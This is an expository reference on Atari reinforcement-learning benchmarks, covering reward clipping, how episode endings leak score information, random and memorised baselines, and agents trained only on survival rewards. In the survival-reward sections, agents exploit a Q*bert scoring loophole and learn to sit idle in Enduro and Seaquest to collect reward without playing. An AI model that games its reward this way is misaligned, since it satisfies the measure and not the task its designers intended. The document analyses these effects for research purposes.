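# Atari games where agents score well with little or no informative reward

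## Rewards, episodes and scores in the Atari benchmark

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Old Atari video games are a standard test, with the game score as the reward. In many of these games, agents reach respectable scores even when they never receive the score during training. Researchers have also corrupted the score on purpose and found that agents still learn to play, but if an agent can play well without the score, this result is weak evidence that it can learn from a corrupted one.

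### The Arcade Learning Environment

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced software of the same name that turns games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, into reinforcement-learning problems. At each step the agent receives a 160 by 210 pixel image of the screen and chooses one of 18 joystick actions (nine stick positions, each with or without the button pressed). The software tracks the score, and the reward for a step is normally the change in score since the previous step. This is called the extrinsic reward because it comes from the game. An episode starts on the first frame after a reset and finishes when the game ends or the number of frames reaches a cap. The cap is there for games such as Tennis, where an agent could otherwise make an episode last forever by never serving.

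Later researchers added further conventions. Agents now usually choose an action every fourth frame and receive several recent frames at once, so they can tell which way things are moving. A standard training run lasts 200 million frames, about 38 days of play at normal speed. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) reports a growing sense that the benchmark is "saturated", but defends it as a tool for studying how algorithms learn. Researchers also still use it to compare algorithms, as in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026).

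Point values differ enormously between games, so most agents train on the sign of the change in score rather than its size. Under this method, called reward clipping, any gain becomes 1, any loss becomes −1, and no change stays 0. Clipping lets researchers use one set of learning parameters for all the games, but, as Castro points out, the agent can't distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000. Even before any noise is added, an agent trained on "the true reward" is therefore maximising something closer to a count of scoring events than to the full score researchers use to judge it.

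The Atari console had no source of randomness, so the same actions always led to the same outcome. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) introduced sticky actions, a setting in which the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action so that memorised action sequences fail. The paper set the probability of a repeat at 0.25, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) still uses that value.

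### How an agent learns from reward

An agent's policy is the rule by which it acts: for every screen it assigns a probability to each action. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, with later rewards counting for less. If r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the next one, and γ (the discount factor) a number a little below 1, the return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps ahead counts for about 0.37 of its full value. Published results give the undiscounted game score, so researchers judge the agent by a different quantity from the one it is trained to maximize. Machado and colleagues remark that agents generally score better when trained with a discount, perhaps because it discourages them from putting off points. The value function, V, is the agent's running estimate of the expected return from a given screen.

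Most of the experiments in the later sections use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO is a policy-gradient method, which means that it adjusts the policy directly, making an action more probable if it turned out better than expected and less probable if it turned out worse. Several copies of the game run in parallel for a fixed number of steps n, usually far fewer than an episode lasts. For each action in the recording the algorithm then estimates an advantage. In its simplest form this is

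A = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ) − V(s₀)

The formula adds the rewards that followed the action to the estimated value of the screen where the recording stopped, sₙ, then subtracts the value the agent expected at the start, on screen s₀.

PPO differs from older methods of this kind by removing the incentive to change an action's probability too much in one update. Let ρ be the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and A its advantage. PPO maximises the average of the smaller of two values, ρA and the same product with ρ clipped to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.2. With that setting, if an action has a positive advantage and an old probability of 0.10, raising its probability above 0.12 doesn't increase the objective any further. This clipping, which is separate from reward clipping, makes it safe to reuse each batch of play for several rounds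 of optimisation. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with A2C and ACER on 49 Atari games. PPO had the best average over the whole of training on 30 games, but over the last 100 episodes ACER led on 28 and PPO on 19. How well training on the true reward works on a game therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the reward.

The procedure does not depend on where the rewards come from. An experimenter can use the clipped score, a constant, a random number or an intrinsic reward without changing the rest of the program. The agent computes an intrinsic reward from its own observations, without the game score. The most common intrinsic reward in this literature is the curiosity reward, which equals the agent's error in predicting what it will see next.

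### What the agent learns from besides the reward

An agent still gets a good deal of information when the score is taken away. The most direct source is the end-of-episode signal, or "done" flag, which marks the point where play has ended and no further reward counts. The term V(sₙ) then drops out of the advantage formula. If rewards are mostly positive, dying loses the agent everything it could still have collected, so it learns to postpone death, whereas it learns to die quickly if rewards are mostly negative. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) warn in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that the signal can leak information about the true reward, since a constant reward for staying alive is enough for a high score in some games. They removed the signal from their own experiments. After a death, their algorithm continued into the next game and used the value function to estimate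 future reward, as it would after any other step.

How much an agent can learn from the end of an episode depends on when episodes end. Many games give the player several lives. Bellemare and colleagues ended an episode only at game over, but DeepMind ended training episodes at every lost life for DQN, the deep Q-network that made the benchmark famous in 2015. *Divergence-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) does the same under the name "episodic life". Machado and colleagues recommend ending episodes only at game over, because lives are game-specific information and because earlier work had found that ending episodes at lost lives can hurt performance. Widely used software libraries also differ: Castro lists Dopamine and Gymnasium, where ending at lost lives is off by default, and CleanRL and StableBaselines3, where it is on. His own DQN runs show that the choice can change the results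 a great deal. Two researchers who both switch the reward off may therefore run quite different experiments. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, one agent would get a signal at every missed ball and the other only after the last.

Smaller conveniences in the training setup can leak information about the score too. *Divergence-Augmented Policy Optimization* also resets a game if 1,000 steps pass without any reward, to keep the agent from getting stuck. This is harmless in ordinary training, but in a run meant to withhold the score it would leak some of that information, because episodes would end sooner for agents that failed to earn points.

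Survival and score are hard to separate even when the agent is not learning. *AtariBench* (2026) tests how well vision-language models, which take in both images and text, play these games. It replaced game over with a fixed 30 seconds of play as its main stopping point. Under the old rule, the length of the evaluation depended on the model's strategy, which depended on the wording of the prompt.

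The game's dynamics, meaning how the screen changes in response to the joystick, are a separate source of information that an agent can observe even without the score. In many games, the events that earn points also visibly change the screen. In Breakout, a brick vanishes when the ball hits it, and the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated with each hit. An agent rewarded for producing screens it cannot yet predict will therefore get some of that reward when it scores.

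After game over, the agent returns to the opening screen, which it has seen more often than any other. Burda and colleagues found that their curiosity-driven agents avoided dying because they could already predict the opening's dynamics well and so received little reward there. Removing the end-of-episode signal does not remove this pressure. A constant reward is the same at the opening screen as anywhere else, so without the signal it gives the agent no reason to avoid a reset. Removing the signal can therefore matter a great deal with a constant reward but hardly at all with a curiosity reward.

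### Informative rewards and the share of the gain

In this report, a reward is informative if replacing it with a constant or random one would clearly lower the trained agent's true score. The test is a no-reward control, which is a training run identical to the main one except that the reward is zero, constant, random or intrinsic. Because the definition depends on this comparison, a game can give points every second and still have an uninformative reward, if the agent would have learned to play the same way from the end of the episode or from the game's dynamics.

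Whether a reward is informative therefore depends on the algorithm, the length of training and the rule for ending episodes, as well as on the game. The choice of control also matters. If the control agent loses a point at every step and still receives the end-of-episode signal, it will learn to die at once, and almost any reward will look informative by comparison. For a score to count as "clearly lower", the gap must exceed the spread between repeated runs. Repeats are few in this field, and both Schulman and colleagues and Burda and colleagues averaged over three runs.

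For a number, one can ask how much of the improvement over random play the control achieves. The random baseline is the average score of an agent that picks actions uniformly at random, and the share of the gain reached without reward is

(control score − random score) / (true-reward score − random score)

In an invented game, random play scores 2, a control that receives no informative reward scores 100, and an agent trained on the true reward scores 400. The control's share of the gain over random play is 98/398, or about 0.25. Although the control scores fifty times as much as random play, three quarters of the gain depends on the reward, so the reward is clearly informative. If a third agent is trained with a noise rate of 0.5, each reward has an even chance of being replaced by a wrong one before the agent sees it. If this agent also scores 100, it has only matched the control, so its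 score is no evidence that it learned anything from the intact rewards, even though a comparison with random play alone would suggest impressive tolerance of noise.

The share is this reference's own measure, not an established one. It is unstable when the denominator is small. If the true-reward agent in the example had reached only 4, the denominator would be 2, and a one-point change in the control's average would move the share by 0.5. The share can be negative, when the control does worse than chance, and it can exceed 1. A poorly trained true-reward agent inflates it, so it is worth checking how good that agent was before relying on a high share. The share is also most informative for one game at a time. Castro shows that even the ranking of two well-known algorithms, DQN and its successor Rainbow, can change with the subset of games being averaged, and he recommends per-game analysis.

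### Human-normalised scores

Most papers report a different ratio. The human-normalised score is

(agent score − random score) / (human score − random score)

so that random play comes out at 0 and a reference human player at 1, or 100%. Its purpose is to make games with different scoring scales comparable. It has the same form as the share above, with a person in place of the true-reward agent, and the two can give very different impressions. If a human scored 30 on the invented game, the control would have a human-normalised score of 98/28, or 3.5, far above human level, while still missing three quarters of what the reward can teach. A superhuman score without reward does not make the reward superfluous.

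The reference values vary from paper to paper. Bellemare and colleagues averaged five episodes played by someone who had never played an Atari 2600 game, and said they intended this to give only a rough sense of level. *Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022), which is about choosing small representative sets of games, lists random and average human scores for 57 games. The two sources compare as follows for five games.

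| Game | Random, Bellemare and colleagues | Random, Aitchison and colleagues | Beginner, Bellemare and colleagues | Average human, Aitchison and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 288 | 210 | 620 | 8,503 |
| Seaquest | 108 | 68.4 | 156 | 42,055 |
| Boxing | −1 | 0.05 | −2 | 12.1 |
| H.E.R.O. | 712 | 1,027 | 6,087 | 30,826 |
| Zaxxon | 0 | 32.5 | 820 | 9,173 |

A score of 1,400 on Seaquest, roughly what DQN reached in tests by Machado and colleagues, normalises to about 27 against the beginner and about 0.03 against the average human. In Boxing the beginner did worse than random play, so normalising to that player would turn good scores negative. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) allows either the average or the best human player as the reference, and the choice changes what a score of 1 means.

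Some of the remaining differences come from the test protocol. Bellemare and colleagues stopped episodes after five minutes of play, while *Deep Double Q-learning* allows thirty. The limit can change how an agent should play. In Demon Attack, a shooting game, Aitchison and colleagues observe that a short limit forces an agent to take risks for quick points, while a long one favours staying alive. Starting positions also differ. Some researchers begin each test with a random number of idle steps, and others begin from a position sampled from a human's game. Machado and colleagues note that no player can score the full 21 points from a late enough position in Pong.

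To keep such differences out of the comparisons, this reference takes its random and human scores from the 57-game table in *Atari-5*, except where an experiment reports a random baseline measured under its own settings. In Double Dunk, only 2.15 points separate random play from the average human, so a small change in raw score greatly changes the human-normalised score. Papers also disagree about the source of the human scores. *Atari-5* took them from the paper on Agent57, a later DeepMind agent, and warns that they differ from those of the professional tester in the DQN work. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) prints matching values, up to rounding, but credits them to that tester.

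## Scores reached by random, constant and memorised play

Some programs play Atari games without looking at the screen, or without generalising from what they see. Their scores show how many points a game gives for little or no skill, which readers need to know before concluding that an agent learned from a corrupted or missing reward.

### Three baselines from 2013

Alongside their learning agents, Bellemare and colleagues ran three kinds of baseline. Random picks a new action uniformly at random on every frame. Const holds a single action for the whole episode. Perturb holds a single action with probability 0.95 and otherwise acts at random. Since there are 18 actions, Const and Perturb each include 18 policies, and they report only the best policy's score from each set on each game.

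Const uses the score, but only to choose which action to hold. Choosing one of 18 actions takes at most log₂ 18, or about 4.2, bits of information per game, whereas a learning agent gets a reward at every step for thousands of episodes. Picking the held action at random would avoid using the score, but the average result would usually be much lower.

The five learning agents used SARSA(λ), an older method that estimates the value of each action as a weighted sum of hand-designed features. Four agents used different sets of features taken from the screen, and the fifth used features taken from the console's memory. Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes and then played 500 test episodes, and the published scores are averages over 30 such runs. The table gives the lowest and highest of the five agents' scores. The beginner played only five of the games.

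| Game | Random | Const | Perturb | Five learning agents | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 288 | 650 | 338 | 755 to 987 | 620 |
| Seaquest | 108 | 160 | 451 | 422 to 665 | 156 |
| Boxing | −1.5 | −25 | −10.1 | −2.8 to 44 | −2 |
| H.E.R.O. | 712 | 0 | 148 | 2,720 to 6,459 | 6,087 |
| Zaxxon | 0 | 0 | 2 | 70 to 3,365 | 820 |
| Freeway | 0 | 21 | 22.5 | 11.3 to 19.1 | – |
| Centipede | 2,805 | 16,527 | 8,937 | 6,162 to 8,804 | – |
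| Video Pinball | 20,021 | 705 | 9,528 | 9,814 to 16,871 | – |
| Tennis | −24 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.2 to −0.1 | – |
| Kung-Fu Master | 488 | 0 | 578 | 3,207 to 19,544 | – |

A baseline beat all five learning agents on 15 of the 55 games in the full results. Const scored highest on nine of these, Perturb on four and Random on two (Asteroids and Video Pinball). A baseline also beat the beginner on Asterix, Seaquest and Boxing, but on H.E.R.O. the beginner scored more than eight times as much as the best baseline.

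In Freeway, constant play scores far better than random play. The player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores a point each time it reaches the far side. Random play moves the chicken up and down about equally, so it almost never gets across. Holding the joystick forward gets it across 21 times despite the cars, while the average human in the 57-game table of Aitchison and colleagues scores 29.6. An agent can therefore earn most of the human score once it discovers that it should keep moving forward.

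Bellemare and colleagues observe that in Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, the best policy they tried was to do nothing. By essentially refusing to play, the agent never loses a point. In Double Dunk this gives a score of 0, compared with −18.55 for random play and −16.4 for the average human. Doing nothing therefore has a human-normalised score of 18.55/2.15, or about 8.6. An agent whose reward has become useless might end up doing nothing too, and appear far better than human.

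To guard against this, the paper proposes a normalisation that puts the worst of the 37 baseline policies (Random, 18 Const and 18 Perturb) at 0 and the best at 1, so only an agent that beats all of them scores above 1. This is a much stricter test than a comparison with random play alone. In Freeway, the random score is close to zero, so dividing by it turns an ordinary score of 10 to 20 into thousands, although an agent with that score does worse than one that simply holds the joystick in one direction.

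### Random play against human play

Eight games in the 57-game table have a negative random or human score, which makes a ratio between the two meaningless. Among the other 49, random play reaches more than a quarter of the average human score on six games, including more than half on Time Pilot and Krull, and less than a tenth on 34. The table below lists the six games along with two that are more typical. Its last column gives the scores that Machado and colleagues obtained with DQN after 200 million frames with sticky actions.

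| Game | Random | Average human | Random / human | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 0.68 | 2,062 |
| Krull | 1,598 | 2,666 | 0.60 | 6,416 |
| Atlantis | 12,850 | 29,028 | 0.44 | 232,443 |
| Crazy Climber | 10,780 | 35,829 | 0.30 | 78,352 |
| Assault | 222 | 742 | 0.30 | 1,425 |
| Name This Game | 2,292 | 8,049 | 0.28 | 3,925 |
| Breakout | 1.72 | 30.5 | 0.06 | 35.1 |
| Enduro | 0 | 860.5 | 0 | 688 |

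Video Pinball probably belongs on the list too. The table gives its random score as 0, which is hard to believe because Bellemare and colleagues measured 20,021, more than the average human's 17,668. Using their figure raises the counts to seven games above a quarter and three above a half.

A high ratio means that a raw score on that game deserves little credit by itself. Pressing buttons at random scores slightly more than 12,000 on Atlantis, so an agent trained on noisy rewards that scores 12,000 has not beaten random play. Atlantis is a shooting game in which stray shots sometimes hit a passing ship. In Enduro, a driving game, the player has to hold the accelerator long enough to overtake other cars, so random play scores nothing, and holding the best single action throughout scores 9 points.

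The ratio can't show that a game's reward is unnecessary. Random play's share of the gain is zero by definition, whether the random score is 0 or 12,850. Anything an agent learns adds to that score, and in Atlantis DQN scores about 18 times as high as random play. The ratio also depends on how good the human was. Random play in Atlantis looks much stronger next to a person who scored 29,028 than next to DQN. The starting score matters too. If every player began with 1,000 extra points, the ratio would rise on every game with positive scores, even though the play was the same.

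The random score depends on the settings. Bellemare and colleagues measured 2,335 in Crazy Climber and 33,058 in Atlantis, while the later table lists 10,780 and 12,850. A difference this large could easily be mistaken for learning if a paper took its random baseline from a source that used different settings.

### The Brute and sticky actions

Machado and colleagues describe a program called the Brute, which improves on random play by doing little more than remembering what worked. It relies on the original emulator being deterministic and starting every episode from the same state.

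The Brute stores its experience as a tree. Each node is a history, meaning the complete sequence of actions and screens since the start of the episode, and each branch is an action that leads to a longer history. The screen serves only as a label. Two histories that end on identical screens are still separate nodes, so nothing the Brute learns at one carries over to the other. At the end of an episode it goes back through the steps in reverse order and updates the value of each action,

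q(h, a) = r + max q(h′, b)

where r is the reward that followed action a, h′ is the history that resulted, and the maximum runs over the next actions b. Any action that the Brute has never tried at a given history counts as −∞. Because the game is deterministic, a single visit is enough to know what an action does, and q(h, a) is the highest score the Brute has so far obtained from that point on.

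In the next episode the Brute replays the best sequence it knows, occasionally trying a random action instead. It does this less often at nodes it has visited many times. A random action usually leads to a history it has never seen, where all actions have the same value, −∞. Because the Brute breaks ties at random, it plays the rest of the episode at random. If its best sequence so far earns 200 points and a random action halfway through leads to a final score of 260, the backward pass makes the new sequence the best one, and the Brute follows it from then on.

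Machado and colleagues ran it for 50 million frames on the five games that the 2013 paper set aside for tuning, and compared it with DQN and a newer version of SARSA(λ) whose features describe the relative positions of coloured blobs on the screen. They then repeated the runs with sticky actions, at the usual repeat probability of 0.25. The Random column comes from the 2013 paper.

| Game | Random | Brute | Brute, sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky | SARSA(λ) | SARSA(λ), sticky |
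|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 288 | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 | 4,173 | 3,411 |
| Beam Rider | 435 | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 | 2,098 | 1,851 |
| Freeway | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 32.1 | 31.8 |
| Seaquest | 108 | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 | 1,340 | 1,204 |
| Space Invaders | 156 | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 | 723 | 583 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute scored about twice as much as either learner in Space Invaders and well above both in Asterix, but it did clearly worse in the other three games. In Freeway it scored 1.1 points, while simply holding the joystick forward scores 21, because the Brute's random departures rarely contain the long run of forward moves needed to cross. In an earlier paper that Machado and colleagues cite, which used a different protocol, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. High Atari scores from that period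 are therefore poor evidence that an agent was responding to what it saw.

With sticky actions, the Brute's scores fell on all five games to almost exactly the level of random play. Each time it switches to a new action, there is a one-in-four chance that the emulator repeats the old one first, so the chance that ten switches all take effect on time is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. Once a delay changes the screen, the history no longer matches the stored one, and the Brute is at an unfamiliar node where it has to guess. DQN's scores barely fell. SARSA(λ) lost nearly a fifth of its score in Asterix and Space Invaders but still played far better than chance.

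Weaker kinds of randomness don't have this effect. Machado and colleagues point out that programs like the Brute still do well when only the starting position varies, whether through idle steps or positions taken from a human's game, because the game is deterministic from then on. In Freeway, idle steps make no difference.

Sticky actions don't catch every agent that ignores the screen, however. If Const is holding the joystick forward, repeating its previous action changes nothing. An agent that still scores well under sticky actions doesn't depend on exact timing, but it may be following a simple habit. A comparison with Const and Perturb exposes such habits, so it complements sticky actions, which expose memorised sequences.

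The Brute receives the true score throughout, so its results aren't evidence about playing without reward. However, an agent rewarded only for staying alive could memorise one long episode in the same way if the emulator is deterministic. Whether such an experiment used sticky actions therefore affects how much skill one can infer from its result.

### Random search over network weights

A random policy can choose actions at random, or it can be an untrained neural network with random weights. Such a network reacts to what is on the screen, and does so the same way each time. Most of these networks play badly. Random search tries a great many of them and keeps the one with the highest score.

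Such and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, used random search as a baseline for a genetic algorithm, which copies the best networks of each generation with small random changes. Across 13 Atari games, random search beat DQN on three, the policy-gradient method A3C on six, and evolution strategies, another method that randomly changes the weights, on three. The genetic algorithm always beat random search, so building on good networks helped. Such and colleagues took the wins over DQN and A3C as a hint that methods that improve a policy in small steps were getting stuck, for example at policies that no small change could improve.

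Random search uses the score to choose the winner, as Const does, and chooses from far more candidates, so these games should not be counted as playable without reward. The search needs only a ranking of whole episodes, not information about which action earned the points. Picking the best of a hypothetical million networks would take no more than 20 bits, since log₂ of a million is about 20.

If a rough ranking of policies is enough to find a good one, noise that averages out over an episode may leave that ranking largely intact. A method can then succeed on a game with heavily corrupted rewards, though it still relies on the information about the true reward that remains in them. Good performance by random search is thus a sign that good policies are easy to find once the score is known, and later work uses random policies to gauge a task's difficulty in this sense. Thirteen games are too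 few to establish how common this is across the benchmark.

### Where near-random play does well

The learning agents of 2013 were weak, so they were easy to outscore. DQN is a stronger comparison, and the runs by Machado and colleagues share most of their settings with the 2013 baselines: a five-minute limit, all 18 actions and, for the learners, a decision every fifth frame. The main differences are that DQN played with sticky actions and trained for 200 million frames. The best baseline still outscores DQN on 11 of the 55 games.

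Uniformly random play beats DQN on five of these games: Asteroids, Elevator Action, Gravitar, Time Pilot and Video Pinball. In Elevator Action, Random scores 1,041 points and DQN scores 6. In four others, Double Dunk, Ice Hockey, Journey Escape and Tennis, a player can lose points, and holding one action beats DQN by losing few or none. In the other two, Berzerk and Centipede, holding one action earns a good positive score. In Centipede it earns 16,527, nearly six times DQN's 2,839 and more than the average human's 12,017.

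For most of the 11 games, the result reflects DQN's limits more than the game's, because the games leave plenty of room for skill. Bellemare and colleagues also tested a planning program that simulated possible futures in the emulator before each move. It scored 63,855 in Time Pilot, where Random got 3,459, and 254,748 in Video Pinball, where Random got 20,021. In the list compiled by Aitchison and colleagues, the original DQN has a median human-normalised score of 83%, and MuZero, a later DeepMind agent that plans with a learned model, has 2,041%. But if an experiment's true-reward agent is no better than DQN, the share of the gain has a zero or negative denominator in the five games where Random beats DQN. A noisy-reward agent that matches the true-reward agent in those games has done no better than random play.

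Two further games are inconclusive. The two papers record Skiing on different scales, and in Montezuma's Revenge DQN and the baselines all score almost nothing. In the remaining 42 games, DQN beats all 37 baselines. The margin is small in Bowling (33.6 against 30), moderate in Freeway (33 against 22.5) and large in Kung-Fu Master (16,473 against 578). In Pong, DQN wins by 15 points, while the best baseline loses by almost the maximum of 21.

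## Agents rewarded only for staying alive

An agent can learn from a reward that is the same at every step and so carries no information about the score. It can increase its total reward only by staying alive longer. In some games this is enough to play well, but in others the agent learns to sit still.

### How a constant reward teaches an agent to avoid death

Suppose an agent gets the same reward c at every step until it dies after T steps. With a discount factor γ, its return from the start is

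c + γc + γ²c + … + γᵀ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

The only quantity in this formula that the agent can influence is T. With γ = 0.99, the returns are as follows.

| Reward per step | End-of-episode signal | Return if the agent dies after 50 steps | Return if it dies after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | yes | 39.5 | 99.3 |
| −1 | yes | −39.5 | −99.3 |
| 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | no | 100 | 100 |

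The first two rows show why the agent delays death when c is positive and hastens it when c is negative. Without the end-of-episode signal, the return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 whatever the agent does, so there is nothing to learn. The agent also learns nothing from a reward of zero, even with the signal. Replacing the score with zeros is therefore a very different control from replacing it with ones, although neither reward contains any information about the score.

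PPO uses the advantage to teach the agent to avoid dying. Suppose the agent expects a return of 80 and the recording covers five steps. If it survives all five and still expects 80 afterwards, the advantage of its first action is about +1. If it dies on the third step, there is no future return to count, and the advantage is about −77. PPO then makes the actions that led up to the death much less likely, even though every reward in the recording was the same.

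The discount limits how far ahead the agent learns to avoid danger. Raising T from 500 to 1,000 adds less than 1 to the return, so a danger 500 steps away barely affects it. The effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps is about seven seconds of play at 15 decisions a second, the usual rate for an agent that acts every fourth frame. An agent that learns to escape each threat as it comes within that range can still survive for a very long time.

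The same formula applies when the constant is only part of the reward, so adding c to every reward adds c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) to the return. If all episodes have the same length, every policy gains the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. Otherwise the constant acts as a bonus for survival if c is positive and a penalty if it is negative. Noise that turns some zero rewards into positive ones has the same effect, on average, as a positive constant.

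### A survival reward on seven games

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, trained agents on a survival reward to check a result about imitation learning (learning from recordings of another player). Their method, D-REX, trains a network to copy a mediocre player, then has the copy play with increasingly random actions. It fits a reward function that rates the less random play more highly, then uses PPO to train a new agent on that reward.

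D-REX maps its learned reward into the range from 0 to 1 before passing it to PPO. An agent whose reward is never negative has a reason to stay alive whatever the reward function has learned, so D-REX might have scored well for that reason alone. The D-REX paper tested this by repeating the training with a reward of +1 at every step.

Each agent trained for 50 million frames, a quarter of the standard run. Brown and colleagues trained three copies with different random seeds and published the best copy's average over 20 test games. The table also lists the random and DQN scores from the earlier sections, where available. DQN trained on the true score, but for 200 million frames and under different settings, so those columns only give a sense of scale.

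| Game | Random | Survival reward | D-REX | Copied player, average | DQN, true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 435 | 5,584 | 7,220 | 1,524 | 4,552 |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 68.9 | 94.7 | 34.5 | 35.1 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 248 | 85.5 | 688 |
| Pong | about −21 | −5.3 | −9.5 | 3.7 | 15 |
| Q*bert | – | 17,074 | 22,544 | 770 | – |
| Seaquest | 108 | 1 | 801 | 524 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 156 | 624 | 1,123 | 539 | 687 |

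Agents trained on the survival reward outscored the copied player's average on Beam Rider, Breakout, Q*bert and Space Invaders, and beat that player's best game on all but Space Invaders. With DQN standing in for an agent trained on the true reward, they reached about 2.0 times its gain on Breakout, 1.3 times on Beam Rider, 0.9 times on Space Invaders and 0.4 times on Pong. These figures are too high because DQN is a weak reference. D-REX, which also never saw the true score, beat it on Breakout, Beam Rider and Space Invaders. Compared with D-REX, which at least used the same algorithm and length of training, the survival agents reached about three quarters of the gain on Breakout and Beam Rider and half on Space Invaders. Publishing only the best of three runs also hides how much the results vary.

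In Breakout, hitting the ball both keeps the player alive and knocks out bricks, so surviving and scoring require nearly the same behaviour. Burda and colleagues also use Breakout as an example of a game where a reward of +1 per step is enough for a high score, though they give no figure. The 68.9 points in the table are about forty times the random score and more than twice the average human's 30.5.

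In Q*bert, D-REX got its score by exploiting a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. The agent with the survival reward also scored far more than the copied player and may have found the same loophole, so its 17,074 points are weak evidence of how well it plays ordinarily.

Pong is the only game on which the survival reward beat D-REX, but both agents lost on average. A match ends when either side reaches 21 points, so winning or losing a point brings the end closer. The survival reward therefore encourages the agent to return the ball but not to put it past the opponent. The survival agent's score of −5.3 is roughly midway between random play and DQN.

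With only the survival reward, the Enduro agent never scored, and the Seaquest agent averaged 1 point per game, with a total of 20 points in 20 games, far below random play. Brown and colleagues explain that in both games an agent can prolong an episode indefinitely by doing nothing. Both agents had learned to collect the survival reward without playing.

D-REX had a similar problem at first. Its learned reward often gave a small positive amount just for being alive, and some agents sat at the start screen to collect it. Brown and colleagues fixed this by adding recordings in which the player does nothing and ranking them last, which trains the reward function to rate waiting poorly. They admit that this puts some knowledge about the games into the method.

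An agent can also survive in Breakout by waiting. The player has to release a new ball after each miss, so an agent that never does so cannot lose. The agent with the survival reward evidently didn't adopt this strategy. Some training software prevents it by releasing the ball automatically after a reset, but Brown and colleagues do not say whether theirs did. The claim that a survival reward is enough for Breakout may depend on this automatic release.

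### A survival bonus on top of the score

In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) kept the game score and added a survival reward to it. They mainly studied an algorithm that learns an extra reward, adjusting it so that the agent scores more points. To test whether this did anything that a constant "live bonus" could not, they trained agents on 15 games using the score alone, the score plus the learned reward, or the score plus a constant 0.01 per step. They used A2C, a policy-gradient method older than PPO, and gave each agent five runs of 50 million steps.

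Agents with the learned reward did better than agents trained on the score alone in all 15 games, and better than agents with the constant bonus in every game except Space Invaders and Asterix. Zheng and colleagues do not directly compare the bonus with the score alone. But in those two games, agents with the bonus did at least as well as those with the learned reward, so the bonus improved on the score alone in at least two games.

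The comparison gives the learned reward an advantage. The researchers tried six values of one setting and four of another for that method, and plotted the best results. They tried four sizes of the bonus on Amidar and Ms. Pac-Man, then used the best one in every game. A bonus tuned for each game might have helped in more of them.

The bonus was also small. At γ = 0.99, collecting 0.01 per step forever is worth 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, the same as one scoring event after reward clipping. The largest bonus they tried was 1 per step, which would have made an endless life worth a hundred scoring events, enough to outweigh the score in many games.

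Even a well-chosen survival bonus might add little in games with mostly positive points, because dying already costs the agent the points it could have gone on to score. The bonus matters most when the agent scores so rarely that dying loses it almost nothing. This experiment measures only the effect of adding a survival reward to the score, so a small effect would not mean that survival is unimportant or that a survival reward would fail by itself.

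Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with PPO on five simulated robots, and the bonus helped on two, Hopper and Walker2d. They argue that the bonus alone would fail on these tasks because it does not reward moving forward. They did not test this, but the failure would be the same as in Enduro, where the agent survives by staying put.

### When a lost life ends the episode

A survival reward depends entirely on when episodes end, so whether losing a life ends the episode matters more here than in ordinary training. Zheng and colleagues ended the episode at every lost life. Brown and colleagues do not say whether they did, but both groups built on OpenAI's Baselines library and kept its default settings for the learning algorithm, so they probably did the same.

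Suppose a Breakout agent has five balls and keeps each one in play for 50 steps. As the first ball comes down, the agent can either hit it and play on for 50 steps, or miss it. If losing a life ends the episode, the return is 39.5 for a hit and 0 for a miss. If only game over ends it, a hit leaves 250 steps of play and a miss leaves 200, so the returns are 91.9 and 86.6. The difference shrinks from 39.5 to 5.3, which gives the agent a much weaker signal to learn from. The two rules are equally informative only on the last ball.

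Training libraries still have different defaults, so a score-trained agent and its "+1 per step" control can follow different rules. The comparison then no longer isolates the effect of the reward.

### Hiding deaths from agents that learn from human preferences

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) treated the end of an episode as leaking information about the task, because they wanted to find out whether an agent could learn from human judgments alone. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair. A network called the reward predictor learned to give higher total rewards to the clips people preferred, and the agent trained on its output. The experiments covered the same seven Atari games that Brown and colleagues later used.

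Christiano and colleagues found that the rules for ending an episode give information about the task even when the agent never sees the reward. The constant-reward formula shows why this is a particular problem for their method. Adding 10 to every predicted reward would leave all comparisons between equally long clips unchanged, so the comparisons cannot determine whether the predicted rewards should be mostly positive or mostly negative. But an agent that sees its episodes end will learn to survive if they are mostly positive and to die if they are mostly negative, regardless of what people preferred.

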